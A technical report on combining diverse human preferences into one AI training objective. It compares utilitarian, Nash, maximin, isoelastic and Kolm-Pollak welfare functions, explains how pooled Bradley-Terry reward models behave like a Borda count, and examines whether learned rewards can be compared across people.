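# Combining many people's preferences into one AI objective with inequality-averse welfare functions

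## How many people's preferences become one objective

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgments about which outputs are better. People disagree about that, but a system that serves all of them needs one objective, so its developers need a rule for combining their preferences. Economists and philosophers have worked on this kind of problem for more than two centuries, in the field now called social choice theory.

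A standard tool in that field is the *social welfare function*, a rule that turns a list of individual utilities into one number for ranking outcomes. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, or for how strongly the person prefers it. The *utilitarian rule* ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities. *Nash welfare* ranks them by the product, which makes sense only when no utility is negative. The *maximin rule* ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. With two people, both responses have a sum of 4, so the utilitarian rule ranks them equally. Nash welfare and the maximin rule both rank the even response higher, because its product is 4 rather than 3 and its minimum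 is 2 rather than 1.

All three rules belong to one family. Each applies the same function to every person's utility and adds up the results. The function rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit of utility counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. The inequality-aversion parameter alpha sets how fast the value of that extra unit falls. At alpha = 0 it does not fall, and the rule is the plain sum. At alpha = 1 the rule is Nash welfare, and as alpha grows without bound the rule approaches maximin.

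### Learning from comparisons

People find it hard to write down what they want from a language model, but much easier to say which of two answers they like better. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train the model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Annotators see pairs of responses to a prompt and pick one from each pair. Developers then fit a *reward model*, typically a neural network that scores any response, to those choices. Finally, they train the system's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its outputs, to earn high scores.

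The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the chance that an annotator prefers y to z is

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The model predicts that y wins half the time when the two rewards are equal, about 73 percent of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and about 88 percent when it is higher by 2. The predictions depend only on this gap, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Fitting the model means choosing r to minimise the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all recorded choices. This penalty grows as the loser's reward rises relative to the winner's.

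The last step maximises average reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. In the idealised solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. Halpern and colleagues point out that a large β can turn a small error in the rewards into a large shift in the model's responses.

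### What pooling leaves out

In the standard pipeline, developers pool everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit one reward model to it. This is reasonable if annotators are noisy judges of a shared standard, and it has worked well on tasks where they mostly agree. Where they disagree, the fitted rewards don't represent any particular person's preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe a "mythical" user whose utility best explains the mixed preferences.

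*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally large parties and three responses, A, B and C. One party assigns them rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 respectively, and the other assigns 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Response | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

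Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of party 1 choose A over B about 62 percent of the time and members of party 2 about 38 percent, so the pooled choices split evenly. The other two pairs also split evenly, so the best-fitting single reward model gives A, B and C the same score. In a finite sample, noise breaks the tie and may favour A or C, which leaves one party with nothing. More data would not help, because the pooled comparisons would look the same if the parties had ranked the responses B, A, C and C, A, B, in which case the compromise would be A.

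If developers record which party made each comparison, they can fit a separate reward model for each of the two parties and combine the models afterwards. Nash welfare and maximin then both select B, while the utilitarian rule ties all three options because each has a sum of 1. The party labels make a compromise possible, but someone still has to choose a rule that favours it.

### Pooling as a voting rule

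Pooling people's preferences already applies a rule for combining them, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to data with hidden context, if it can give each response any score, ranks responses by their *Borda count*. This is the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives, and ranking by it matches the voting rule of the same name. This happens because, at the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each response equals the win rate in the data. Predicted win rates rise with reward, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher reward.

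Win rates carry little information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the pooled reward model learns to leave it out. Average utility falls because the students who needed the grant lose a great deal, while the majority gains only a little convenience.

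*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a numerical example of the same problem. Suppose 70 percent of people gain 1 unit from an option and 30 percent lose 10. Average utility is then −2.3. But the majority choose the option 73 percent of the time, which alone gives it a pooled win rate of 51 percent, so the pooled model scores it above the alternative. Making the minority's loss a thousand times larger would not change this result, because the minority already reject the option almost every time.

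Still, pooling does not always work against compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes three equally common types of reader. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second reverses these rewards, and the third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. The sum favours long or short summaries. The Borda count narrowly favours medium ones, as would Nash welfare and maximin. In the Pell Grant case, by contrast, maximin would favour the low-income students if missing the grant leaves them worse off than anyone else. Pooling therefore corresponds to no particular value of alpha. Its result can match the inequality-averse answer or differ greatly from it, depending on how preferences are distributed.

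The learned objective also depends on which responses the developers show people. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and a second group gives them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the comparison pool from 2 to 4 percent reverses the learned order of the other two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

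Could a cleverer method recover the average utility from anonymous comparisons? In general, no. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that different populations with different averages can produce identical data, and Gölz and colleagues measured the damage. Their yardstick, *distortion*, is the best achievable average utility divided by what a method delivers, in the worst case. Let beta (a different quantity from the training β above) stand for how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion much below beta/2 when beta is large. RLHF does worse, with at least about beta, and its distortion can grow exponentially in beta once the policy has to stay close to the original model. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the beta/2 bound. (It trains a policy to hold its own in pairwise votes against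 any rival, and shares only a name with Nash welfare.)

These are worst cases, and results improve under milder assumptions. If disagreement has the same random pattern for every response, pooling ranks responses by average utility. Aouad and colleagues assume only that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their mean, and they recover the right ranking by changing the loss function. In a simulation with artificial users, this cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But symmetry fails when a small group has a great deal at stake. All this work also targets the plain sum of utilities, which is only one member of the family of welfare functions.

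A separate line of research tests pooling against basic principles of fair aggregation. The weakest is the *Pareto principle*, under which society should rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Pooled Bradley-Terry rewards satisfy this principle when each response can have any score. But real reward models have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they compute scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the Pareto principle can fail in the simplest version of this approach, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. One set of weights has to fit every comparison, and pairs with common or large feature differences influence the weights most. The model can misorder a pair on which everyone agrees because the two responses differ in a way that the data rarely test.

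Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found the same failure in richer models, both polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They restored the principle for linear rewards in an idealised setting where comparisons point evenly in all directions and have equal length, which suggests that the choice of comparison data matters as much as the choice of model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm for linear rewards that violates the principle less often than the usual fit. Unanimity among thousands of annotators is rare, so the practical harm may be modest, but every standard voting rule satisfies the principle in an ordinary election.

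### Choosing the rule openly

The alternative is to estimate each person's or group's utilities separately and then apply a stated social welfare function. *Assistance games* formalise this idea. In the original version, a robot acts for one human and has to learn that human's payoffs from behaviour. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the model to N humans who may want very different things. Each person h has a private reward function R_h, and the robot tries to maximise a social welfare function W(R_1, …, R_N). Fickinger and colleagues mention the sum and the minimum as candidates for W and analyse the sum.

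When the game has only one human, that person shares the robot's goal and has every reason to teach it honestly. With several, each person wants the robot to favor them and may exaggerate. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that the only procedures immune to such strategy restrict the possible outcomes to two, let one person choose, or pick at random between procedures of those kinds. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), found a partial solution. The robot learns from work that people do for their own benefit, so misrepresenting their preferences means giving up some of that benefit. In a vote with three people and three options, this cut the manipulable share of possible preferences from a third to a ninth. Pooled reward learning can also be manipulated, because the Borda count rewards strategic answers.

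Distinguishing different people's preferences in the data requires more comparisons from each person. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one that is evenly split and cares intensely, though an egalitarian rule may need to treat them differently. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences and so to optimise any social welfare function.

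Rankings are much easier to collect than utilities, but a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits how they can be combined. Arrow considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent social ranking. He required a method to respect unanimous preferences and to rank A against B based only on how people rank A against B. He proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all of these conditions.

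In practice designers give up the last condition, and the choice of method can then determine which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom 4 rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, puts A first, and ranked pairs puts B first.

Numerical utilities offer a way around Arrow's result because they contain information that rankings lack. The sum of utilities compares A with B using only people's utilities for A and B, respects unanimity, and has no dictator. But the numbers must be comparable between people. In the example of Zhong and colleagues, the three options tie. Doubling party 2's rewards leaves that party's ranking unchanged, but the sums become 1, 1.5 and 2, and C wins.

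Anyone using the family first has to settle whether learned rewards are comparable in this way. Shirali and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they are. If the collective ranking must be the same for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons, then under weak conditions it has to come from a weighted sum, which excludes both Nash welfare and maximin. The family's form also needs a defence. Symmetry gives each party the same say even if one of them has far more at stake, and separability, which means using one term per person, gives people unaffected by a choice no influence on the comparison.

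A coin toss between A and C gives each party an expected reward of 1/2, as B does, but it is certain to leave one party with nothing. The family's definition does not specify whether the toss is as good as B.

The choice also depends on alpha. In the original example, any value above zero selects B. If B's reward drops to 0.4 for each party, A and C have a higher plain sum than B. The usual form of the family is the isoelastic function, which sums u^(1−alpha)/(1−alpha). Under this function, B wins only when alpha is above about 0.24. Someone has to decide whether alpha should be above or below that threshold, and whether the same value should apply to the length of a summary and a student's chance of paying for college.

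## Inequality aversion and the welfare functions that express it

Suppose an AI system can give two people utilities of (9, 1) or (4, 4), where utility means how good the outcome is for each person. The first option has the larger total, 10 against 8, but the second is equal and gives the worse-off person 4 instead of 1. Alpha sets how much total utility a rule gives up for a more even distribution, and so determines which option the rule ranks higher.

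### The transfer principle

Economists usually define inequality aversion through a thought experiment that goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920. Move some utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, and stop before they change places. According to the *Pigou-Dalton principle*, this makes the outcome better. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) gives a formal version, in which outcome x is strictly better than outcome y if

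y_j > x_j > x_i > y_i and x_i + x_j = y_i + y_j,

and everyone other than i and j has the same utility in both. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) applies the condition to wealth, where the transfer can be an actual payment. Nobody can literally hand over utility, so here the "transfer" is only a way of comparing two distributions with the same total. By this principle (8, 2) is better than (9, 1), and (7, 3) is better still.

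Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, uses a weaker version that requires only that the transfer not make the outcome worse. The plain sum ranks (9, 1) and (8, 2) equally, so it satisfies this version but not the strict one.

For a rule that adds up some function g of each person's utility, the principle determines the general shape of g. Say the transfer moves d units from a person with utility b to a person with utility a. Social welfare then changes by

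[g(a + d) − g(a)] − [g(b) − g(b − d)].

The first bracket is how much the receiver's gain adds to the sum, and the second is how much the giver's loss subtracts from it. The difference has to be positive for every such transfer, so the same d units must add more to g at a low level than at a high one. A function like this is strictly *concave*, meaning that its slope falls as u rises. The square root is an example, and going from (9, 1) to (5, 5) raises the sum of square roots from 4 to about 4.47. With squaring, which is not concave, the same transfer lowers the sum from 82 to 50.

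*Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) credits this result to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who proved in 1970 that an increasing, concave function is necessary and sufficient. Later work extended the result to rules that are not sums of one term per person, so the principle alone does not single out the family. For example, rank-dependent (Gini) rules, which weight people by their rank from worst-off to best-off, can also satisfy it.

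The principle does not rank (9, 1) against (4, 4), because the totals differ. A much more demanding principle called *Hammond equity* drops the equal-total condition. It says that a change that narrows the gap and helps the worse-off person leads to an outcome at least as good, however much the better-off person loses. Even (1.2, 1.1) would then be at least as good as (9, 1). Most people who care about inequality presumably would not go that far, and a parameter lets them specify how averse to inequality they are.

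### The isoelastic family

The isoelastic function gives social welfare as

W(u) = Σ u_i^(1−α) / (1−α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1,

W(u) = Σ log u_i for α = 1.

Dividing by 1 − α keeps W increasing in everyone's utility. When α is above 1, u^(1−α) falls as u rises, and the negative denominator reverses this. At α = 1 the denominator is zero, so each term is replaced by log u. This is the limiting case, because subtracting 1/(1−α) from each term doesn't change the ranking of outcomes for the same group of people, and the resulting term, (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α), approaches log u as α approaches 1. A sum of logarithms ranks outcomes exactly as the product of utilities does, so this case is Nash welfare.

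The slope of each term, u^(−α), is the person's *social weight*, the value to society of giving that person a little more utility. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, interpret α as roughly the percentage by which this weight falls when the person's utility rises by 1 percent. The function is called "isoelastic" because that percentage is the same at every level of utility.

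In the example, the person with utility 1 has 9^α times the weight of the person with utility 9. At α = 0.5 that is 3 times, so a small transfer from the better-off person to the worse-off one is worthwhile if more than a third of the utility reaches the recipient. That threshold falls to a ninth at α = 1 and to 1/81 at α = 2.

The rule ranks (9, 1) and (4, 4) equally at alpha = 0.5, where it compares sums of square roots, because 3 + 1 equals 2 + 2. It ranks (9, 1) higher when alpha is below 0.5, since that option has the larger total, and (4, 4) higher when alpha is above 0.5. At alpha = 1, for example, it compares the products, which are 9 and 16. Alpha would have to exceed about 6.2 for the rule to rank (1.2, 1.1) above (9, 1), as Hammond equity permits.

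Strictly speaking, the limit as alpha grows is *leximin*, a refinement of maximin that compares the worst-off people first and moves to the next worst-off if they tie. Maximin ranks (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) equally, but leximin ranks the first higher, as does the welfare function for every finite alpha.

When alpha is 1 or more, the formula also gives the lowest possible score to any outcome that leaves someone with zero utility, however well everyone else does. Developers can avoid this by adding a constant to each utility, but the constant also changes people's relative weights. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, define a person's utility as how accurately the training data represent that person's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their experiments they add 0.5 to each utility and use the equivalent of alpha = 6. This gives a person at 0.6 about 4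 times the weight of a person at 0.9, when the ratio would be about 11 without the added 0.5.

### The equally distributed equivalent

The values of W are hard to interpret. For (9, 1) the formula gives 8 at alpha = 0.5 and about −1.1 at alpha = 2. Atkinson's 1970 paper offered a more readable measure, which he applied to incomes. As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, he asked what level, if everyone had it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution. He called it the *equally distributed equivalent*. For the isoelastic function it is

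E(u) = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

or the geometric mean when alpha = 1. Mathematicians know this expression as a power mean. The *Atkinson index* is 1 − E/mean, the share of the total that society could give up without loss of social welfare if it distributed the rest equally.

| Alpha | Weight at utility 1 relative to utility 9 | Equally distributed equivalent of (9, 1) | Atkinson index | Higher-ranked option |
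|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | (9, 1) |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.20 | tie |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.40 | (4, 4) |
| 2 | 81 | 1.8 | 0.64 | (4, 4) |
| no upper limit | no upper limit | 1 | 0.80 | (4, 4) |

At alpha = 1, giving both people 3 is as good as (9, 1), even though the total is 40 percent lower. So (4, 4) is better than (9, 1).

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, notes that a power mean rises with its exponent unless all the utilities are equal. The equally distributed equivalent therefore falls as alpha increases, and a comparison with an even distribution can switch only once. A comparison between two uneven distributions can switch more than once. The plain sum ranks (2, 2, 9) above (1.9, 5, 5), by 13 to 11.9. Nash welfare reverses this ranking, by 47.5 to 36. Once alpha passes about 14.5, the first distribution ranks higher again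 because its worst-off member has 2 instead of 1.9. Raising alpha gives more weight to the worst-off, and at high values a small loss to them can outweigh a large gain to someone only slightly better off.

Dalton had already proposed an index of income inequality, which Sattinger (2019) gives as one minus the ratio of average utility to the utility of the average income. Its weakness is that it depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set. If two people have incomes of 9 and 1, and utility is the square root of income, Dalton's index is about 11 percent. Adding 1 to everyone's utility lowers it to about 7 percent, while Atkinson's index is 20 percent in both cases. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, and Aaberge (2017) recounts that Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper.

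### Why these functions and no others

Many functions are concave, so the isoelastic form needs a further argument. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions that lead to it. The first few are that the ranking is continuous, places an outcome higher when everyone gains, treats people symmetrically, and ignores anyone whose utility is the same in both options. Under these conditions, and with three or more people, a theorem associated with the economist Gérard Debreu shows that the ranking must order outcomes by a sum, Σ g(u_i), with the same g for everyone.

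The next condition is *homotheticity*, which means that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes a ranking. The form of g follows in a few steps, which are easiest to see if g has a slope g′ everywhere.

1. Take one person at utility a and another at utility b. The ratio g′(a)/g′(b) says how large a small loss to the second person can be, per unit gained by the first, before the change stops being worthwhile.
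2. Multiply all utilities by c. The gain and the loss both grow by the factor c, so their ratio stays the same. Since the ranking does not change either, the acceptable rate of exchange must be the same as before: g′(ca)/g′(cb) = g′(a)/g′(b).
3. Set b = 1 and choose units so that g′(1) = 1. Then g′(ca) = g′(c) × g′(a). Doubling utility, for example, must multiply the weight by the same factor wherever it starts.
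4. The only continuous positive functions that behave like this for every c are powers, so g′(u) = u^(−α) for some number alpha.
5. Integrating gives u^(1−α)/(1−α), or log u when alpha = 1. The strict Pigou-Dalton principle requires the slope to fall, which means alpha must be above 0. The weak version also admits alpha = 0.

Now replace homotheticity with a different condition, that *adding* the same constant to everyone's utility never changes a ranking. The argument is parallel. The rate of exchange has to satisfy g′(a + c)/g′(b + c) = g′(a)/g′(b). Setting b = 0 and g′(0) = 1 gives g′(a + c) = g′(a) × g′(c). This time equal steps up the scale must multiply the weight by equal factors, and only exponentials do that. So g′(u) = e^(−κu), where kappa (κ) is positive if the rule is averse to inequality. Integrating and dropping a constant factor leaves

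W(u) = Σ −e^(−κu_i),

the Kolm-Pollak function, named after Kolm and the economist Robert Pollak. Unlike the isoelastic function, it accepts negative utilities. Its equally distributed equivalent is −(1/κ) log[(1/n) Σ e^(−κu_i)]. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, point out that giving everyone a extra units raises this figure by exactly a. The figure approaches the plain average as kappa approaches 0 and the minimum as kappa grows.

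In the running example, (9, 1) and (4, 4) tie when e^(−9κ) + e^(−κ) = 2e^(−4κ), which happens at κ ≈ 0.13. Larger values of κ favour (4, 4).

The two families respond differently when the scale changes:

| Change to all utilities | Options | Nash welfare (alpha = 1) | Kolm-Pollak (kappa = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 1) or (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (9, 1) |
| Add 10 | (19, 11) or (14, 14) | (19, 11) | (19, 11) |
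| Double | (18, 2) or (8, 8) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) |

Adding 10 to every utility reverses the Nash ranking because the products become 209 and 196. Any constant above 3.5 also reverses it. Doubling every utility reverses the Kolm-Pollak ranking because kappa is measured per unit of utility and must be halved to compensate. The plain sum and the maximin limit are the only rules whose rankings stay the same under both changes.

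The isoelastic function needs a meaningful zero, and Kolm-Pollak needs a meaningful unit. Kolm-Pollak therefore has a limited advantage for rewards from the Bradley-Terry model, which have an arbitrary zero. The advantage is limited because when developers fit a separate reward model to each person or group, each model has its own arbitrary constant, and differences between these constants can change the rankings that either function produces. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every party's rewards, large enough to keep all values positive, and acknowledge that a different constant could lead to a different policy.

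### Converting between notations

Papers on AI use the isoelastic family under several names and with conflicting symbols. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), as in this report, a higher alpha means more aversion to inequality. Other researchers label the exponent itself, so their parameter falls as aversion rises. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) calls the exponent p, and *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a guide to income statistics, calls it a. *GTAlign* (2025), which combines a user's welfare with a score for the language model's own welfare, is especially easy to misread because it calls the exponent rho and uses alpha for the weight on the user. Its final choice, the square root of the product of the two welfare scores, corresponds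 to alpha = 1 in this report.

| Work | Its parameter | Conversion | Plain sum | Nash welfare | Maximin limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues; Layard and Oparina | alpha | none needed | 0 | 1 | +∞ |
| Zhong and colleagues; Heidari and colleagues | alpha | 1 − their alpha | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Cousins; Pardeshi and colleagues, 2024 | p | 1 − p | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Ding and colleagues; *GTAlign* | rho | 1 − rho | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
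| Pardeshi and colleagues, 2026, power means | q | 1 − q | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Pardeshi and colleagues, 2026, Kolm-Pollak | q | kappa = −q | 0 | not in family | −∞ |
| *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* | a | 1 − a | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

Some of these works use the sum and others the power mean. The two rank outcomes identically because one is an increasing function of the other. Cousins prefers the power mean because it stays in the same units as utility, so errors of a given size are comparable across values of alpha.

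The table does not apply to losses. Machine-learning systems often minimise a loss for each group instead of maximising a utility, and Cousins shows that fairness then requires an exponent of at least 1. Squaring losses, for example, is inequality-averse. Losses of (9, 1) give a sum of squares of 82, while losses of (5, 5) give 50, and the lower sum is better. Defining utility as negative loss doesn't generally solve the problem, because most power functions need non-negative inputs.

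### Money and utility

People often support redistribution because an extra £100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists call this the *diminishing marginal utility* of money. This reason involves no inequality aversion in the sense used here, and a strict utilitarian can accept it.

Suppose utility is the square root of money, and one person has 81 while another has 1. Their utilities are 9 and 1, which sum to 10. If they split the money equally, each has 41 and a utility of about 6.4, for a sum of about 12.8. The plain sum is much higher after the split, even though it gives no weight to how evenly utility is distributed.

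Inequality aversion proper goes further. Utilities of (4, 4) correspond to 16 units of money each, or 32 in total. A rule that ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1) would give up 50 of the 82 units to reach equality. That loss may seem very large, or it may seem reasonable given how badly off the second person was. Diminishing marginal utility can't justify the loss, since the utility figures already include that effect.

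The two effects combine into one curve when an analyst looks only at money. If the marginal utility of money y is proportional to y^(−η), with η below 1, and society applies alpha to the resulting utilities y^(1−η), the social weight on an extra unit of money is proportional to

y^(−[η + α(1−η)]).

With η = 0.5 and alpha = 0.5, the combined exponent is 0.75. A pure utilitarian who believes that η is 0.75 would make exactly the same choices about money, so we can't distinguish the two views by observing those choices. Layard and Oparina note that when economists estimate a concave social welfare function over income, they typically attribute the curvature to money's falling marginal utility and assume the underlying rule is a plain sum of utilities.

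Heidari and colleagues use the same formula in this utilitarian way. They start with benefits, such as the salary a model predicts for each person, apply a concave function that represents how a risk-averse individual would value each benefit, and average the results. Learned preference strengths, however, should already reflect how much each extra pound matters to the person. An AI developer who starts from them and borrows an alpha from studies of income would risk counting that effect twice.

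### The priority view and the utilitarian objection

The main philosophical case for a positive alpha is the *priority view*, or prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the recipient is. Derek Parfit named the view in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*

Parfit began with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get treatment and special schooling, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thought there was still a strong case for the city. A utilitarian has to choose the suburb, while a prioritarian can choose the city if the difference in gains is not too large.

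Parfit distinguished prioritarianism from valuing equality itself. Egalitarians who value equality itself think it is bad if some people are worse off than others, so they have to accept that making the better-off worse off would be an improvement in one respect, even if it benefited no one. Parfit called this the *levelling down objection*. Prioritarians avoid it because they care about how badly off someone is in absolute terms. Parfit compared this to breathing at high altitude, which is hard whether or not anyone else is lower down.

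In the additive family, each person's term depends only on that person's utility and rises with it, so (9, 1) ranks above (1, 1) for any finite alpha. Heidari and colleagues give a less extreme example with five people. One model gives everyone a benefit of 0.8, and another gives 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The isoelastic function favours the second model at any alpha below about 65, whereas a measure of inequality alone would favour the first.

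The legal scholar Matthew Adler developed the priority view into a method for evaluating government policy. His *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) defends ranking policies by summing a concave function of each person's well-being, and treats the isoelastic form as a leading candidate. Layard and Oparina place Jeremy Bentham at alpha = 0 and John Rawls at the opposite limit, although Rawls himself was more concerned with the distribution of rights, income and similar goods than with utility. The priority view covers the range between them but gives no reason for choosing one value of alpha over another.

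Utilitarians object that a unit of utility is worth the same whoever gets it. Moving from (9, 1) to (4, 4) takes 5 from one person to give 3 to another. If the numbers already include everything that makes the outcome good or bad for each person, utilitarians see no reason for the smaller benefit to count for more. They can also explain why the priority view seems attractive. In ordinary life, badly off people usually gain more from the same help, so it may be hard to imagine a case in which they gain less. Aouad and colleagues rely on a more formal defence of the plain sum, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about choices under risk.

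Prioritarians can reply that many people are inclined to choose the city in Nagel's case, even though the case stipulates a smaller gain for the disabled child. This is some evidence for their view, but only if readers hold the sizes of the gains fixed, which is difficult when nobody has defined a unit of utility.

That difficulty affects the mathematics too. Taking the square root of every utility in the running example turns (9, 1) and (4, 4) into (3, 1) and (2, 2). A prioritarian who uses alpha = 0.5 on the original utilities and a utilitarian who adds up the square roots will agree about every choice. They disagree about ethics only if something other than the welfare function establishes which scale measures utility correctly. In preference learning, the scale comes from the Bradley-Terry model's assumption about how choices depend on rewards.

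## Whether people's learned preferences can be put on one scale

Comparing (9, 1) with (4, 4) makes sense only if a utility of 4 means the same thing for both people. *Interpersonal comparability* is the assumption that we can compare levels or differences of utility between people. Developers who fit a reward model to each person's choices can't simply assume this, because the choices don't determine the zero or the unit of each person's scale.

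### What choices leave open

The zero point of a person's learned reward scale is arbitrary because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 19 and 14 fit a person's choices just as well as 9 and 4, and collecting more comparisons from that person will never reveal which pair is right.

The unit is uncertain because some people choose more consistently than others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to model this. The probability of a choice is proportional to e^(su), where u is its utility and s measures how closely the person's choices follow their utilities. At s = 0 the person chooses at random, and as s grows without bound, the probability that they take the best option approaches 1. Choices reveal only the product of s and u. Someone who picks y over z 88 percent of the time may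 have a utility gap of 2 and an s of 1, or a gap of 1 and an s of 2.

Suppose one person gains 1 unit from response y and another loses 1 unit from it. The first reads both responses carefully (s = 2) and the second is in a hurry (s = 1), so they choose the response they prefer 88 and 73 percent of the time, respectively. Standard reward models set s to 1 for everyone and learn gaps of 2 and 1. The sum of the learned rewards then favours y, although the true gain and loss cancel out.

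Pooling everyone's choices into one model has the opposite effect. Aouad and colleagues proved that when rewards are linear and the differences between responses' features are normally distributed, the pooled model recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. An evenly split choice has a variance of 0.25, while one that goes the same way 99 percent of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so the most consistent people have little influence on the model. Aouad and colleagues regard this as a serious error, because in their model the most consistent people are those who care most. But they assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If consistency also reflects patience or reading speed, separate reward models would give careful annotators too much influence.

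People's choices alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones that fit the same behaviour, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to get what they least want.

### How the scale changes the answer

Adding 10 to every utility in the running example reverses the Nash ranking. Changing only one person's scale can reverse the maximin ranking too. If we add 10 to the second person's utilities, the options become (9, 11) and (4, 14). Nash welfare now favours the first option by 99 to 56, and maximin favours it by 9 to 4. The ranking by plain sum doesn't change, since both totals rise by 10.

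If we instead change the unit by doubling the second person's utilities, the options become (9, 2) and (4, 8). The sum now favours the second option, by 12 to 11. Nash welfare still favours the second option, because both products have doubled.

In the isoelastic formula, multiplying one person's utilities by k multiplies that person's term by k^(1−α). Doubling someone's rewards doubles the weight of their term at α = 0, leaves the ranking unchanged at α = 1, and halves the weight at α = 2. If a reward model exaggerates how much a person cares, that person gains influence when α is below 1 and loses it when α is above 1.

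The table shows whether each rule's rankings always survive a change of scale.

| Rule | Add the same constant for everyone | Add a different constant for each person | Multiply everyone by the same factor | Multiply each person by a different factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (alpha = 0) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nash welfare (alpha = 1) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Other isoelastic rules | no | no | yes | no |
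| Maximin limit | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kolm-Pollak | yes | no | no | no |

Every rule is affected by at least one of the four changes. Apart from Nash welfare, the isoelastic rules with a positive, finite alpha need both a meaningful zero and a unit that everyone shares.

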